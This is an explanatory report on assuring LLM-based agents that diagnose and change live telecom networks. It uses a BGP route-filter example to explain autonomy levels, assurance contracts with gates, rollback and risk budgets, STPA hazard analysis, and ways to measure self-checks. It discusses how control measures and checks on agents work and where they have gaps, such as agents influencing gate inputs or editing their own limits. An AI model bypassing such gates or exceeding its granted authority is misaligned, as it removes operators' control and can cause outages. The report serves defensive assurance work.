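# Assuring autonomous agents that check their own reasoning in operational networks

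## What a network agent does and what assuring it means

An operational network is a live network that people depend on, such as a mobile phone network, the links between a cloud company's data centers, a bank's internal network or a power grid's control network. Its operators work mostly from a network operations center, where they watch alarms and measurements, trace faults, handle complaints, plan capacity and change equipment settings. Technicians travel to the sites for physical work, such as replacing a circuit board. Changes carry much of the risk. In *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* (autonomous networks), TM Forum, an association that writes operations standards for telecom companies, attributes the overwhelming majority of outages to human error during changes. TM Forum gives no figure and promotes automation, but its belief helps explain why operators want software to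 take over more of the work.

A network agent is software built on a large language model that reads network data, plans over several steps and uses tools to diagnose or change a network. Many agents check their own reasoning before they act. Pearce (2026) reports in *Autonomous networks are one thing* that operators mostly use agents to analyze data, find faults and recommend actions, and hope later to let them act without a person. Pearce asks how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if the operator cannot prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits.

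### Routers, BGP and one small change

A router receives packets of data and passes each one toward its destination. To choose the next hop, it looks up the destination address in a table whose entries are blocks of addresses, called prefixes. The prefix 203.0.113.0/24 covers the 256 addresses that share its first 24 bits. A longer prefix covers fewer addresses; a /25 covers half as many as a /24. When two entries match a packet, the router uses the one with the longer prefix, so a stray long prefix can divert traffic from its proper path.

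Routers fill these tables by exchanging messages under a routing protocol. Between separately run networks, that protocol is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Over a BGP session, a router tells its neighbor which prefixes it can reach. Basic BGP does not check whether an announcement is true or wanted, so operators add route filters, which are rules that let some announcements through and block the rest. A filter is a few lines in the router's configuration, the text that sets how the device behaves. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every permitted state of the network, however the routers are configured.

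Suppose an operator has a new customer who holds 203.0.113.0/24 (in reality a block reserved for examples). The operator has three routers, A, B and C, each with a BGP session to the same outside provider. These sessions exist only for this customer. The operator wants all three routers to announce 203.0.113.0/24 to the provider. This outcome, stated without the device commands that produce it, is the operator's intent. Two invariants constrain the change. No router may announce a prefix longer than /24 to the provider, and no router may announce an internal address, which for this operator means anything inside 10.0.0.0/8. Both kinds of leak are possible because the routers' tables contain many internal prefixes, as well as the customer's block split into two /25 halves, which engineers use to spread traffic inside the network. The operator asks a network agent to write the route filter.

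On one common family of routers, a single line can do the job:

`ip prefix-list TO-PROVIDER permit 203.0.113.0/24`

This permits exactly that prefix, and the router rejects whatever no line permits. Here is a version that looks nearly the same:

`ip prefix-list TO-PROVIDER permit 203.0.113.0/24 le 32`

The ending "le 32" also permits every longer prefix inside the block, so both halves leak. A correct line can also fail if the agent attaches it to incoming announcements instead of outgoing ones, or attaches it on A and B but leaves out C. Respecting the invariants isn't enough either, because a filter that rejects everything leaks nothing but prevents anyone from reaching the customer through the provider.

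### From typed commands to agents

For decades, an engineer would have typed that line into each router. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes this old model as workable while networks changed slowly. Experts watched the network through support systems, analyzed incidents and applied changes by set procedures. Scripts then took over the repetitive steps. Closed-loop automation added feedback, so software could monitor the network, analyze what it found, plan a correction and execute it. These systems could run complex procedures, but people had designed all the reasoning in them.

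Scripts of this kind still do a lot of work. The American operator Verizon made more than 70 million automatic configuration changes in 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon*, which draws on an interview with Yago Tenorio, the company's chief technology officer. Tenorio said that rule-based scripts had made them: "There were no tokens in the loop this year." (Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes.) The 70 million changes are therefore evidence for automation, but not evidence for or against agents.

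When a problem does not fit an automated system's rules, staff reassess the situation, alter the workflow or write another script, according to *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026) by the NGMN Alliance, an association led by mobile operators. Most automation also works within only one domain, such as the radio network or the core, so a fault that crosses domains still needs several teams. One response was intent-based management, in which the operator declares an outcome and the management system works out the steps. In the NGMN Alliance's example, the intent is "Maintain 15 ms latency", and an agent turns it into short-lived goals that change as conditions change.

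At first, machine learning models only advised. They predicted traffic or flagged anomalies, while people or fixed software made the final decision. An agent can instead be part of the control loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of four steps that most agents share: observe, reason, act, update. For the route filter, the agent observes by reading the configurations of A, B and C and the prefixes in their tables. It reasons about what it has read and drafts a line. It acts by calling a tool that writes the line to a router or, if it isn't authorized to do that, by giving the draft to an engineer. It then updates its memory with the result and repeats the cycle until a stopping condition is met.

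This makes an agent more flexible than a script, but also creates new ways for it to fail. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors can accumulate from one round to the next and that some actions have irreversible effects. If the agent misses the /25 halves when it first reads the tables, every later step relies on incorrect information.

Larger designs split the work among several agents. In the NGMN Alliance's illustration of fault management, a customer's ticket starts a coordinating agent, which sends the case to an agent for the radio network. That agent returns a probable cause with limited confidence. The coordinator then consults the core network's agent, which may identify a different cause and propose a conflicting repair, and the coordinator has to resolve the disagreement. NGMN presents this design as a target and does not report that any operator runs it in this form.

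### Three things called self-verification

A vendor who says that an agent verifies its own work may mean any of three quite different arrangements. Al-Refai and colleagues survey agent designs for each.

The model may simply reread its own reasoning. It gets its draft filter back with a request to look for mistakes, then revises it. But if the model wrote "le 32" because it misunderstands what those words do, it brings the same misunderstanding to the rereading. Only measurement can show how often rereading still helps.

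A second model may review the draft, as when a "reviewer" agent critiques what a "coder" agent writes. Because the reviewer did not write the draft, it may catch errors the writer missed. But two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake about router syntax, and a reviewer given only the writer's summary of the tables will also miss the /25 halves.

The agent may instead call an external tool that uses the configurations and routing tables to compute which prefixes each router would announce. With the faulty line, the output includes 203.0.113.0/25, regardless of how any model interprets "le 32". Tools can still fail for other reasons, such as a bug, an outdated copy of the configuration, or an agent that submits the wrong file or misreads the result.

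In the strict sense, self-verification means that an agent checks its own reasoning or answer with the same model that produced it. Only rereading fits this definition. A check is independent if its errors come from a different source than the agent's. A computing tool can meet that standard, most clearly when the agent cannot choose whether to run it or what input to give it. Review by a second model falls between self-verification and an independent check, and is more independent the less training, context and instruction the two models share.

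### Assurance, trustworthiness and trust

Assurance means gathering and weighing evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The use has to be stated because evidence for one use may not apply to another. For example, an agent's long record of correct route filters provides little evidence about whether it should switch off radio cells at night to save energy.

Assurance also differs from prediction. Many operators test changes on a network digital twin, a virtual copy kept in sync with the real network. A twin can estimate what an action will do, but Belter and Głąbowski observe that it cannot, on its own, determine whether the action should go ahead under current conditions. In the example, a twin might correctly show the /24 reaching the provider from all three routers without establishing whether the customer holds the block or whether another team is halfway through replacing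 router C.

The answer can also become outdated. Belter and Głąbowski focus mainly on networks where several automatic controllers run at once. For example, one controller raises throughput while another cuts energy use. Each decision is sensible by itself, but together they degrade the service. Evidence about the agent alone does not cover this risk, because a change that passed every check may rest on assumptions that another controller undoes minutes later.

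Trustworthiness is how much an agent deserves to be relied on. Al-Refai and colleagues define a trustworthy agent as one that anticipates, withstands, recovers from and adapts to disturbances such as faults, unfamiliar conditions and attacks, while staying within acceptable operating bounds. They divide trustworthiness into five dimensions: safety and respect for constraints, robustness and reliability, transparency, accountability, and privacy and security. Trust is how much people actually rely on the agent. People can easily trust an agent more than the evidence supports, as when an engineer who has approved fifty good filters approves the next one unread, or less than it deserves, as when a team retypes every correct filter by hand.

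Industry documents tend to conflate trust with trustworthiness. According to the NGMN Alliance, operators will not adopt high autonomy until they have as much confidence in the AI as in an experienced engineer, which is a statement about trust. The Alliance also proposes a "dynamic trust" score, but bases it on measures of trustworthiness: decision accuracy, the success rate of changes and false positive rates. The distinction matters in practice because an impressive demonstration can raise trust in a system without making it more trustworthy.

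### The autonomy levels

An autonomy level is a step on a scale from only giving advice to acting without prior human approval. Telecom operators mostly use the scale in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), which divides operations into five activities and classifies each by whether people or the system perform it.

| Level | Name | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
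|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 | High autonomy | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5 | Full autonomy | System | System | System | System | System |

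At Level 2, an engineer decides on the route filter and software installs it. At Level 3, the system takes part in the decision under human oversight. At Level 4, the system decides on the filter and installs it, and people take part only in setting the aim. The NGMN Alliance describes the same shift in terms of the human's role. A human "in the loop" takes part in the process, for example by approving a change, while a human "on the loop" steps in only in exceptional circumstances.

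A Level 4 network still has an operations team, just as a Level 4 car still has a driver's seat, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*. TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management is to handle at least 90% of sub-scenarios automatically, while keeping manual review for certain repairs.

The scale is easy to misread for two reasons. First, Levels 1 to 4 apply to selected scenarios, each a type of operation in one part of the network, so a company can truthfully report Level 4 for radio faults and Level 2 for nearly everything else. Second, the table records who does the work but not how well, so an agent that decided on the "le 32" filter and installed it unaided would fit the Level 4 column. TM Forum has separate indicators for results, such as repair times, which the level number does not include.

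### Where operators stand in 2026

The NGMN Alliance reported in August 2026 that most operators are at Level 2 or 3 and aim for Level 4 in chosen scenarios over the next few years. Survey results are less consistent. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that in TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. It also cites an Accenture study that found 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. Both surveys place roughly four in five operators below Level 3, but the results differ on how far below. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% of operators report a highly autonomous network. Companies largely grade themselves in such surveys, and TM Forum has found its own assessment tool too subjective and too high-level, so small differences between these numbers mean little.

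Agents are newer still. Almost a third of respondents to TM Forum's survey had introduced generative AI into network operations, but most were still planning for both generative AI and agents.

Verizon makes one of the bolder public claims in *Architecting autonomy*, saying that it is piloting agents that run around the clock and respond to anomalies by changing configurations, resetting network elements, or opening a high-priority ticket when a problem needs a person. By this account, the agents may do the first two without prior approval. Verizon does not list the settings they may change or the checks a change must pass. It also says that faults that took teams hours now take under two minutes, but the example Tenorio showed Fierce Network, in which a tool repaired an outage in midtown Manhattan in 90 seconds, was a simulation. Verizon as a whole is only nearing Level 3, and Tenorio would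 not give a date for Level 3 or Level 4. *Where the agentic world kicks in* (Blackman, October 2026) described Verizon as keeping control of intent, outcomes and guardrails while agents reason and act.

The French operator Orange talks more cautiously. In *Prioritise AI outcomes over agent numbers, says Orange* (Tomás, 2026), Philippe Ensarguet, its vice president of cloud and software engineering, describes a path from assistance to supervised agents, then to autonomy within bounds, and finally to coordination across domains. By September, *The Agentic Network* (RCR Wireless News, 2026) was summarizing his steps as assisting, recommending, acting within defined boundaries and orchestrating. Orange applies agents to 5G security, cloud operations, radio energy use, lifecycle management and incidents. Ensarguet did not say in Tomás (2026) which step each use had reached, so it remains unclear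 what an Orange agent may do without approval.

Other well-known claims are harder still to connect to agents. Fierce Network reports that T-Mobile's technology chief said the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026. A language model, conventional optimization software, or both could have made them. T-Mobile has also claimed "Level 4.5" for a customer-experience platform, but TM Forum's table has no such level. China Mobile says Level 4 autonomy in its operations centers cut back-office maintenance labor and average repair time by about 30%. These gains are useful, but the company reported them itself, and they measure speed and cost, not how often the system made a wrong change.

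Some designs vary the need for approval from case to case. TeckNexus describes one in which engineers approve actions after reading the agent's analysis, but low-risk actions that policy has cleared in advance run without human involvement if the model's confidence is high. The model's assessment of itself therefore helps determine whether it may act alone. Vendors place the responsibility for setting such conditions with their customers. Nokia's Oguz Sunay told Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks* that AI can help find the best action, and that the operator defines the conditions under which it can happen. For the route filter, the operator would have to specify whether the agent may write to router A at all, what must be true of the filter first, and what evidence the agent must provide.

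## Setting what the agent may do and what evidence it owes

How good a network agent has to be depends on what it may do. An agent that only suggests route filters can be wrong fairly often and still save time, because an engineer reads each suggestion before using it. An agent that writes filters to routers A, B and C can cut off the customer with one bad line. So the operator should write down the agent's authority before judging its ability.

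Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey research on agents for network and IT operations and propose a form for this document, which they call an operational assurance contract. It is a specification, not a legal agreement. It ties each grant of authority to the evidence, checks and records that must accompany it, and it has five terms:

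C = (T, R, G, U, B)

T stands for the permitted tools, R for the required evidence, G for the gates, U for the duties of rollout, rollback and audit, and B for the budgets.

### The five terms

Permitted tools fall into three groups. Read tools query the network, propose tools produce reports, plans or draft configurations, and execute tools change something. Ordinary access to a router doesn't clearly separate these groups. An agent with an unrestricted command line on router A has execute authority, even if it is instructed only to read. Bilal and colleagues therefore recommend narrow tools that accept only fixed kinds of input.

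Required evidence is what the agent must collect before it reaches a conclusion or acts. It must appear in the evidence trace, which records the tools the agent called and what each returned. If the agent says it checked router C, for example, the trace must contain the output from router C. Bilal and colleagues class policies and configuration baselines as authoritative, runbooks and tickets as advisory, and chat logs and outside documents as untrusted. The agent may take ideas from an untrusted source, but it needs an independent check before using that source to justify a write.

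A gate is a check that a proposed action must pass and that the agent cannot bypass. Formally, it is a function that takes the action, the trace, the operator's policy and the invariants, and returns 1 (allow) or 0 (deny). A result of 1 gives assurance only about the properties that the gate models.

The rollout, rollback and audit duties set how widely to apply a change at first, when to reverse it and what record to keep. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, concentrate on the record. They want a durable "commit point" between tentative planning and accountable action to record the authorization, the effect and any duty to undo it. Suppose the agent's write to router B takes effect but the agent never receives confirmation. An engineer sees a problem and restores B by hand, and then the agent retries. If both of the agent's attempts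 carry the same identifier, the receiving system can recognize the retry as a duplicate and ignore it. Otherwise the retry reinstalls the filter that the engineer just removed.

Erman and colleagues also warn that if the policy server fails and the agent falls back to a looser rule, the network can look healthy while it runs without a safeguard. They present a design for their architecture and a plan for validating it, but report no test results.

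Budgets cap the agent's tool calls, tokens, time and risk. The first three need only a counter. The risk budget, ε, is the maximum allowed probability that an action the agent commits will violate policy or an invariant. An operator has to estimate that probability over a declared set of cases, with an independent way to detect violations. If an agent completes n independent trials without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is about 3/n, so a limit of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 trials without a violation.

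An agent satisfies the contract only if its whole trace does. The agent can therefore breach the contract even when its filter is correct, for example by guessing the right line without reading router C's table.

### From read-only assistant to closed-loop controller

Bilal and colleagues fill in the five terms for four rungs of a ladder. The table condenses their version.

| Rung | Tools | Required evidence | Gates | Rollout, rollback and audit | Budgets and success criteria |
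|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search, summarize, suggest queries | Observations with their sources and, where available, their age | Redaction of sensitive data, mandatory citations, rate limits | Keep the trace; no rollout duty | Limited tool calls; faster searches, few false citations |
| Diagnostic analyst | Also query measurements and run diagnosis tools | Competing hypotheses, evidence for each, checks for contradictions | Citations to tool output, stop rules, escalation; no unsupervised writes | Report that includes discarded hypotheses; handover if doubt remains | Limited diagnosis time; correct cause on the shortlist |
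| Planner-executor with limited writes | Also draft changes and apply them through approved tools | Exact change, preconditions, risk estimate, proof that rollback is ready | Policy and invariant checks, approvals, rollback conditions | Staged rollout, signed change record, observation period | Limited risk and time; no violation of a checked invariant |
| Closed-loop controller | Read and execute continuously within a narrow range | Continuous trace, trigger for each action, proof of recovery | Strict limits on actions, constant monitoring, automatic rollback | Signed action log, regular audit of repeated actions | Limited frequency of action; faster repair, long-run stability |

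TM Forum's autonomy levels describe who does the work, whereas these rungs also specify the controls required around it. The biggest step is to the planner-executor, where the agent first has execute tools. From that rung up, a failure can cause an outage, whereas failures at lower rungs mostly waste time or mislead an engineer.

Bilal and colleagues propose the contract as a template and do not suggest that anyone has validated every term at every rung. Their last column also mixes budgets with success criteria, which an operator should keep apart. A budget determines when the agent must stop, while a success criterion helps the operator decide whether the agent was worth using.

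### Deriving limits from possible harm

Operators can work out which limits to write into the template by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that engineers use in aviation and other high-risk fields. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out its four stages. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, maps who or what controls each part of the system, works out how each control action could become unsafe, and then builds scenarios that would produce those unsafe actions. Operators can apply STPA at the design stage or to a system already in use.

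For the route filter, losses include nobody being able to reach the customer and the customer's traffic taking a wrong path. Google training slides from USENIX (2025) advise leaving causes out of the losses. "The filter is wrong" would be a poor entry, because a customer can become unreachable for many other reasons. A hazard is a system state, such as router B announcing a /25 to the provider, that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The network can stay in that state for some time before a loss occurs, which gives the operator a chance to correct it.

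Google's reliability engineers describe a missed chance of this kind in a USENIX article. Google's software cut a service's computing quota when the service consistently used less than its allotment. In 2021 the software received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a smaller quota. The system held the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. The engineers had paid close attention to the adjustment algorithm but less to the data that fed it. A network agent's inputs also need close attention, since a stale routing table can do as much damage as a badly written line of configuration.

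In STPA, a control action can be unsafe in four ways, and all four can occur when the agent installs the filter. The agent may fail to act, leaving router C without the filter. It may act incorrectly, such as by writing "le 32". It may act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, such as by writing to C while another team is replacing it. Or it may stop too soon, so that A announces the customer's block but B and C do not.

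Each hazard is then inverted to get a constraint. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also adds an "if-then" constraint for when the system enters the hazardous state anyway. "A router announces a prefix longer than /24" becomes "no router may announce a prefix longer than /24", which is one of the two invariants in the example. The if-then constraint is that if a router does announce one, the system restores the previous configuration within a fixed time.

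Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, start a step earlier, with everyone the agent could affect. They ask what each person or group values and define losses as harm to those things. For the filter, this includes people the operator might forget, such as the rightful holder of an address block that a customer falsely claims. The contract should therefore require proof of who holds the block.

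Doshi and colleagues then turn requirements into rules that software can enforce, sorting actions into those it always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking and those that need a person's confirmation. They tested the rules on a formal model of a calendar agent, not on a running agent. Without the rules, an analysis tool quickly found ways for private data to leak into an email. Once the rules were added, it found no violation among the bounded sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The researchers also advise preferring narrow agents, whose requirements are easier to state precisely, and this advice suits the route filter.

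### A contract for the route filter

The example belongs on the planner-executor rung, where the agent may propose a change and execute it within limits.

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Read the configurations and routing tables of A, B and C, the customer register and the change calendar. Draft the filter `TO-PROVIDER`. Install it on outgoing announcements to the provider, one router at a time. Restore a saved configuration. Nothing else. |
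| Required evidence | Configuration and routing table of each router, at most 10 minutes old; proof that the customer holds 203.0.113.0/24; no other open change on the three routers; a saved configuration of each |
| Gates | Router and operation are within scope; the computed announcements to the provider are exactly 203.0.113.0/24; an engineer approves |
| Rollout, rollback and audit | Install on A, then B, then C, with 10 minutes of observation after each. If any other prefix goes out, restore the saved configuration within 60 seconds. Record the intent, trace, gate results, approver and outcome. |
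| Budgets | 12 read calls; 3 drafts; 50,000 tokens; 20 minutes from request to final draft; 1 installation per router, plus restoration; ε = 0.001 |

The limits of 12 read calls and 60 seconds come from Bilal and colleagues' worked test of a filter change. The other numbers are illustrative, and an operator would have to set its own. The gate requires exactly one prefix because the sessions exist only for this customer. This condition enforces both invariants and the intent, so a filter that blocks everything also fails.

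Stop rules define when the agent must give up and hand its trace to an engineer. Here it stops when it exhausts a budget, lacks a required item, fails the gate on its third draft, gets repeated contradictory readings from a router, or needs a tool that is not on its list. If it stops partway through the rollout, the system restores the routers already changed.

Bilal and colleagues add a rule for ambiguous requests. If two drafts pass every check but would send some traffic along different paths, the agent must ask the operator which one to use. If the gate had tested only that the /24 goes out, the correct line and the "le 32" line would both have passed, even though they could steer traffic differently.

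Even clear stop rules can fail to end a run. Bilal and colleagues note that their procedure is certain to finish only if the counters keep rising toward finite limits and the stop rules take effect. An agent that produces one empty plan after another makes no tool calls, so it would never reach the limit of 12 calls, but the 20-minute limit would still stop it.

Limits can also interfere with each other. The agent needs eight calls to gather its evidence: two for each router, one for the customer register and one for the change calendar. If the engineer takes half an hour to approve, the six router readings expire. Repeating them brings the total to 14 calls, and the agent has to stop although nothing is wrong. It is better for the gate to take its own fresh readings, which also removes the agent's influence over the readings the gate uses. Bilal and colleagues treat the balance between constant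 refusals and overly permissive execution as an open research problem.

These terms bind an agent only if it cannot edit them. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a design in which agents can submit plans but cannot modify the contract, and software around them rejects operations outside their scope.

### The harms that nobody wrote down

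A contract covers only what its writers thought of, so even a careful grant of authority leaves gaps. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) examines an instruction to an agent that tests a client's websites for weaknesses. The instruction names the domain, permits two kinds of web request and caps the total at 10,000, but it does not settle exactly which addresses are in scope or whether the agent may make the lower-level connections that a web request depends on. The paper's formal version has no separate condition for the time window, although the window matters in practice.

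A July 2022 outage at the Canadian operator Rogers makes the objection more serious. It lasted more than 24 hours and affected over 12 million customers, the business news outlet BIV reported. According to a review published by the Government of Canada (2024), staff had removed a policy filter from the configuration of distribution routers, and a flood of routing information then overwhelmed the core routers.

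Rogers did have a written procedure for risky changes. According to the executive summary of the *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* from Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, Rogers first rated the seven-phase upgrade "High" risk. Because the earlier phases had gone well, an algorithm lowered the rating to "Low" for the sixth, which included the change that caused the outage. The procedure then no longer required extra scrutiny, higher approval or laboratory tests, which might have caught the error.

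Bilal and colleagues propose a risk score that would behave differently:

risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Blast radius estimates how much the change could affect, novelty is how far the change is from patterns known to be safe, and coverage is how thoroughly the tests exercise what the change touches. Skipping laboratory tests raises this score, whereas at Rogers a low score meant staff could skip the tests. However, the operator chooses the weights α, β and γ, and an operator who gave most of the weight to novelty could repeat Rogers' mistake.

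The contract partly answers the objection by listing what the agent may do and forbidding the rest. If its writers forget an operation, the agent cannot perform it. That does not help when they forget a condition on a permitted operation. For example, if nobody had thought to require proof of who holds the address block, every gate would pass a filter that announces someone else's addresses.

Some limits cap the harm from a fault, whatever its cause. According to BIV, the Rogers review concluded that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the outage. In the example, the provider could close a session that delivers more than one prefix. That would contain the "le 32" error, a missing filter and many unforeseen faults, but it would also take that session offline.

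A systematic search also leaves fewer gaps. Google's engineers write in the USENIX article that STPA uncovered hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, and that each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. They do not say how many scenarios it missed. Using a language model for the analysis adds another source of error. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted analysis tools and finds hazards that an ordinary analysis never identifies, such as unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved validation errors.

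The objection is a good reason not to treat a contract as complete, but a written contract is still better than unwritten limits, which have the same gaps and are harder to inspect.

### What studies have demonstrated

Bilal and colleagues also asked whether assurance has kept pace with the authority agents receive. They searched 16 groups of sources up to 28 August 2026, found 4,886 records and kept 185 as evidence. Most of these cover supporting methods, such as network verifiers that predate language models. Only 28 directly study language-model systems on operations tasks, and only 13 of those evaluate an operational system. The other 15 are benchmarks, frameworks and safety evaluations.

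Of the 13 systems, one is a read-only assistant, seven diagnose faults and five have limited write access. The evidence for six of the eight that only read or diagnose draws on production use or real incidents, compared with one of the five that can write. Four of those five executed changes, mostly in sandboxes or other controlled settings. In one study, a GPT-4 agent carried out 150 Linux administration tasks inside an isolated container.

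Each part of the route-filter contract has some support, but none of the 13 studies surveyed showed the full chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. None included an independent assessment of the rollback mechanism either.

No second person independently repeated the survey's screening and coding, and its team calculated no measure of agreement and registered no protocol in advance. With only 13 systems, one misread paper could overturn a finding of "none", although the team has published its coding for others to check. Companies also describe some agents only in engineering reports or product documents, or not at all. Outsiders can learn little, for example, about Verizon's pilot agents, which may change configurations. The survey supports the claim that nobody in its sample has demonstrated the full chain, but not the stronger claim that nobody has built it.

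The survey is also a poor guide to how capable current agents are, because only five of its 185 records date from 2026 and several of the systems used models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But even with a better model, the missing tests of independent checks and rollback would still be needed.

### Delegation as a claim

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, argue that handing control to software is a claim that needs evidence. They distinguish a system's authority from the quality of its decisions. Google's B4, a conventional controller that steers traffic between data centers, is allowed to act within a narrow scope using explicit models. A language-model assistant may draw on much broader knowledge but have no authority to apply the change it drafts.

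None of the recent systems compared in one review goes beyond supervised control, in which software handles routine work within set limits and passes unusual cases to people. Confucius, a language-model system with two years in production, reaches that level and verifies a workflow before any step that may change the network. The comparison fits the survey's findings, but its ratings are the review team's own approximate judgments, and the review and the survey draw on some of the same papers.

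Zhang and colleagues start from the difference between diagnosing a fault and acting on it. A good benchmark score can show that an agent finds faults, but not that its changes will stay within scope, comply with policies elsewhere in the network or be recoverable if they go wrong. For each delegated action, they want a record that links the original intent to the affected equipment, the checks, the approval, the rollout and the conditions for recovery.

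The agent's own quality matters even when the gates are strong. Zhang and colleagues hold that verification and rollback limit risk but cannot make up for inadequate capability. Suppose a gate misses one wrong filter in a hundred. Five bad filters per thousand drafts get through if half of the agent's drafts are wrong, but only one does if a tenth are wrong.

Requiring evidence can look circular, since an agent cannot build a record of safe changes until someone lets it make changes. Zhang and colleagues point to ways around this, including replays of past incidents, emulated networks, shadow operation (where the agent makes decisions that nobody applies), and staged rollout.

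The evidence also goes out of date, because a new model, prompt, document collection or workflow can change the agent's behavior. Zhang and colleagues want operators to recheck the case for delegation after such updates and to reduce autonomy if a problem appears. If the operator replaces the model behind the route-filter agent, then under a cautious contract the agent would immediately lose the installation tool and could only read and propose until it passes the tests again.

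## Having the agent check its own reasoning

The contract for the route filter allows the agent three drafts, and only a draft that passes the gate can reach a router. The agent can check each draft for mistakes before submitting it. How much this helps depends largely on whether the check can go wrong in the same way as the draft.

### Five ways to check a draft

The simplest method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so five runs of the same request can produce different filters. If four runs produce the exact /24 and one adds "le 32", a majority vote discards the bad line. Voting removes occasional errors but not those the model makes every time. If the model has learned that such filters normally end in "le 32", all five runs agree on the wrong filter, and their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation.

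Comparing the answers also takes care, because two filters can be worded differently and have the same effect. In *Can You Check That?*, Masood and Nofal (2026) split each answer to one of their network tasks into separate rules, and keep a rule if the models that wrote it hold at least half of the voting weight. They warn that combining rules this way can produce an incoherent answer even when each rule is plausible.

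In critique and revision, the model is asked to find and fix mistakes in its own draft, usually in the same conversation. This can catch a filter wrongly attached to incoming announcements, or a plan that leaves out router C, because the conversation contains everything needed to see the mistake. But it also contains the agent's first reading of the tables and its argument for the draft, so any gap in that reading carries over to the critique.

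In a fresh-context review, the same model starts a new session that contains only the intent, the raw configurations and tables, and the draft, without the argument behind it. A chance misreading may not recur, but anything the model learned wrongly in training will. In a stricter variant, the draft is also hidden, so the model solves the problem from scratch and software compares the two answers.

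A reviewer model from another developer also has different training, so it may know the filter syntax when the agent's model does not. Both models can still make the same error if their training text overlaps or if the reviewer reads a summary written by the agent. An operator that runs its agent in-house may also have to send router configurations to an outside company. Masood and Nofal try to limit this exposure by using small local models wherever they can.

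The remaining option is to train the model to check itself, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. Their model attempts each mathematics problem eight times, and a simple program labels each attempt right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. The researchers discard malformed attempts, draw from a varied set of problems and balance each batch so half the attempts are right. The model is then given a problem with one of its own answers, judges whether the answer is right, and is rewarded only if its verdict is correct.

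This worked, at least for small models. The share of correct verdicts on solutions written by another model rose from 45.6% to 62.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 64.5% to 69.5% for one with 7 billion. Learning to solve problems evidently does not teach a model to check solutions as well. Training the same models only to solve problems raised the smaller one's checking accuracy by 0.4 points and the larger one's by 4.4, and lowered that of a third, mid-sized model by 4.6.

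One step in the recipe limits what it can fix. Chen and colleagues discard every problem on which all of the model's attempts are wrong, because such problems are usually too hard for the model to learn much from. These are the problems on which the model errs consistently, and voting and rereading fail on them too. The recipe also needs labels. A rule-based verifier could supply them for route filters, but an operator who has such a verifier can simply run it on the draft.

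### Measuring what a check adds

A checker can be accurate but useless. If 95% of an agent's drafts are right, a checker that passes everything gives the correct verdict 95% of the time and catches no errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts minus the answering model's accuracy without a checker.

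Three quantities determine it. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, and t the share of right drafts that the checker accepts. Let f be the false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong drafts that the checker accepts (papers on language models usually call this the false positive rate). Then

verifier gain = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p

The fraction is the share of accepted drafts that are right. The gain is positive only if the checker accepts right drafts more often than wrong ones (t > f), so a checker that accepts both equally often adds nothing, however strict it is. Lu and colleagues tested the measure by pairing 12 solvers with 12 checkers and letting each solver retry until the checker accepted an answer. The actual improvement followed the predicted gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

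The illustrative numbers below show the effect of f. They assume 1,000 drafts, of which 800 are right, and a checker that accepts 95% of the right ones.

| False acceptance rate | Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Right among accepted | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 760 | 120 | 86% | 6 points |
| 20% | 760 | 40 | 95% | 15 points |
| 2% | 760 | 4 | 99.5% | 19.5 points |

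In the first row, the checker rejected 80 bad filters, but about one in seven of the filters it accepted is still wrong. It also rejected 40 good filters, which meant another draft for the agent or extra work for an engineer. Published false-accept rates are not always comparable, because Masood and Nofal use the term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which would be 14% in the first row instead of 60%.

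The contract's risk budget allowed one violation per thousand committed actions. The best checker in the table lets through 4 wrong filters among 764, or about 5 per thousand. If every wrong filter broke an invariant, the checker would need a false acceptance rate below roughly 0.4% to meet the budget by itself.

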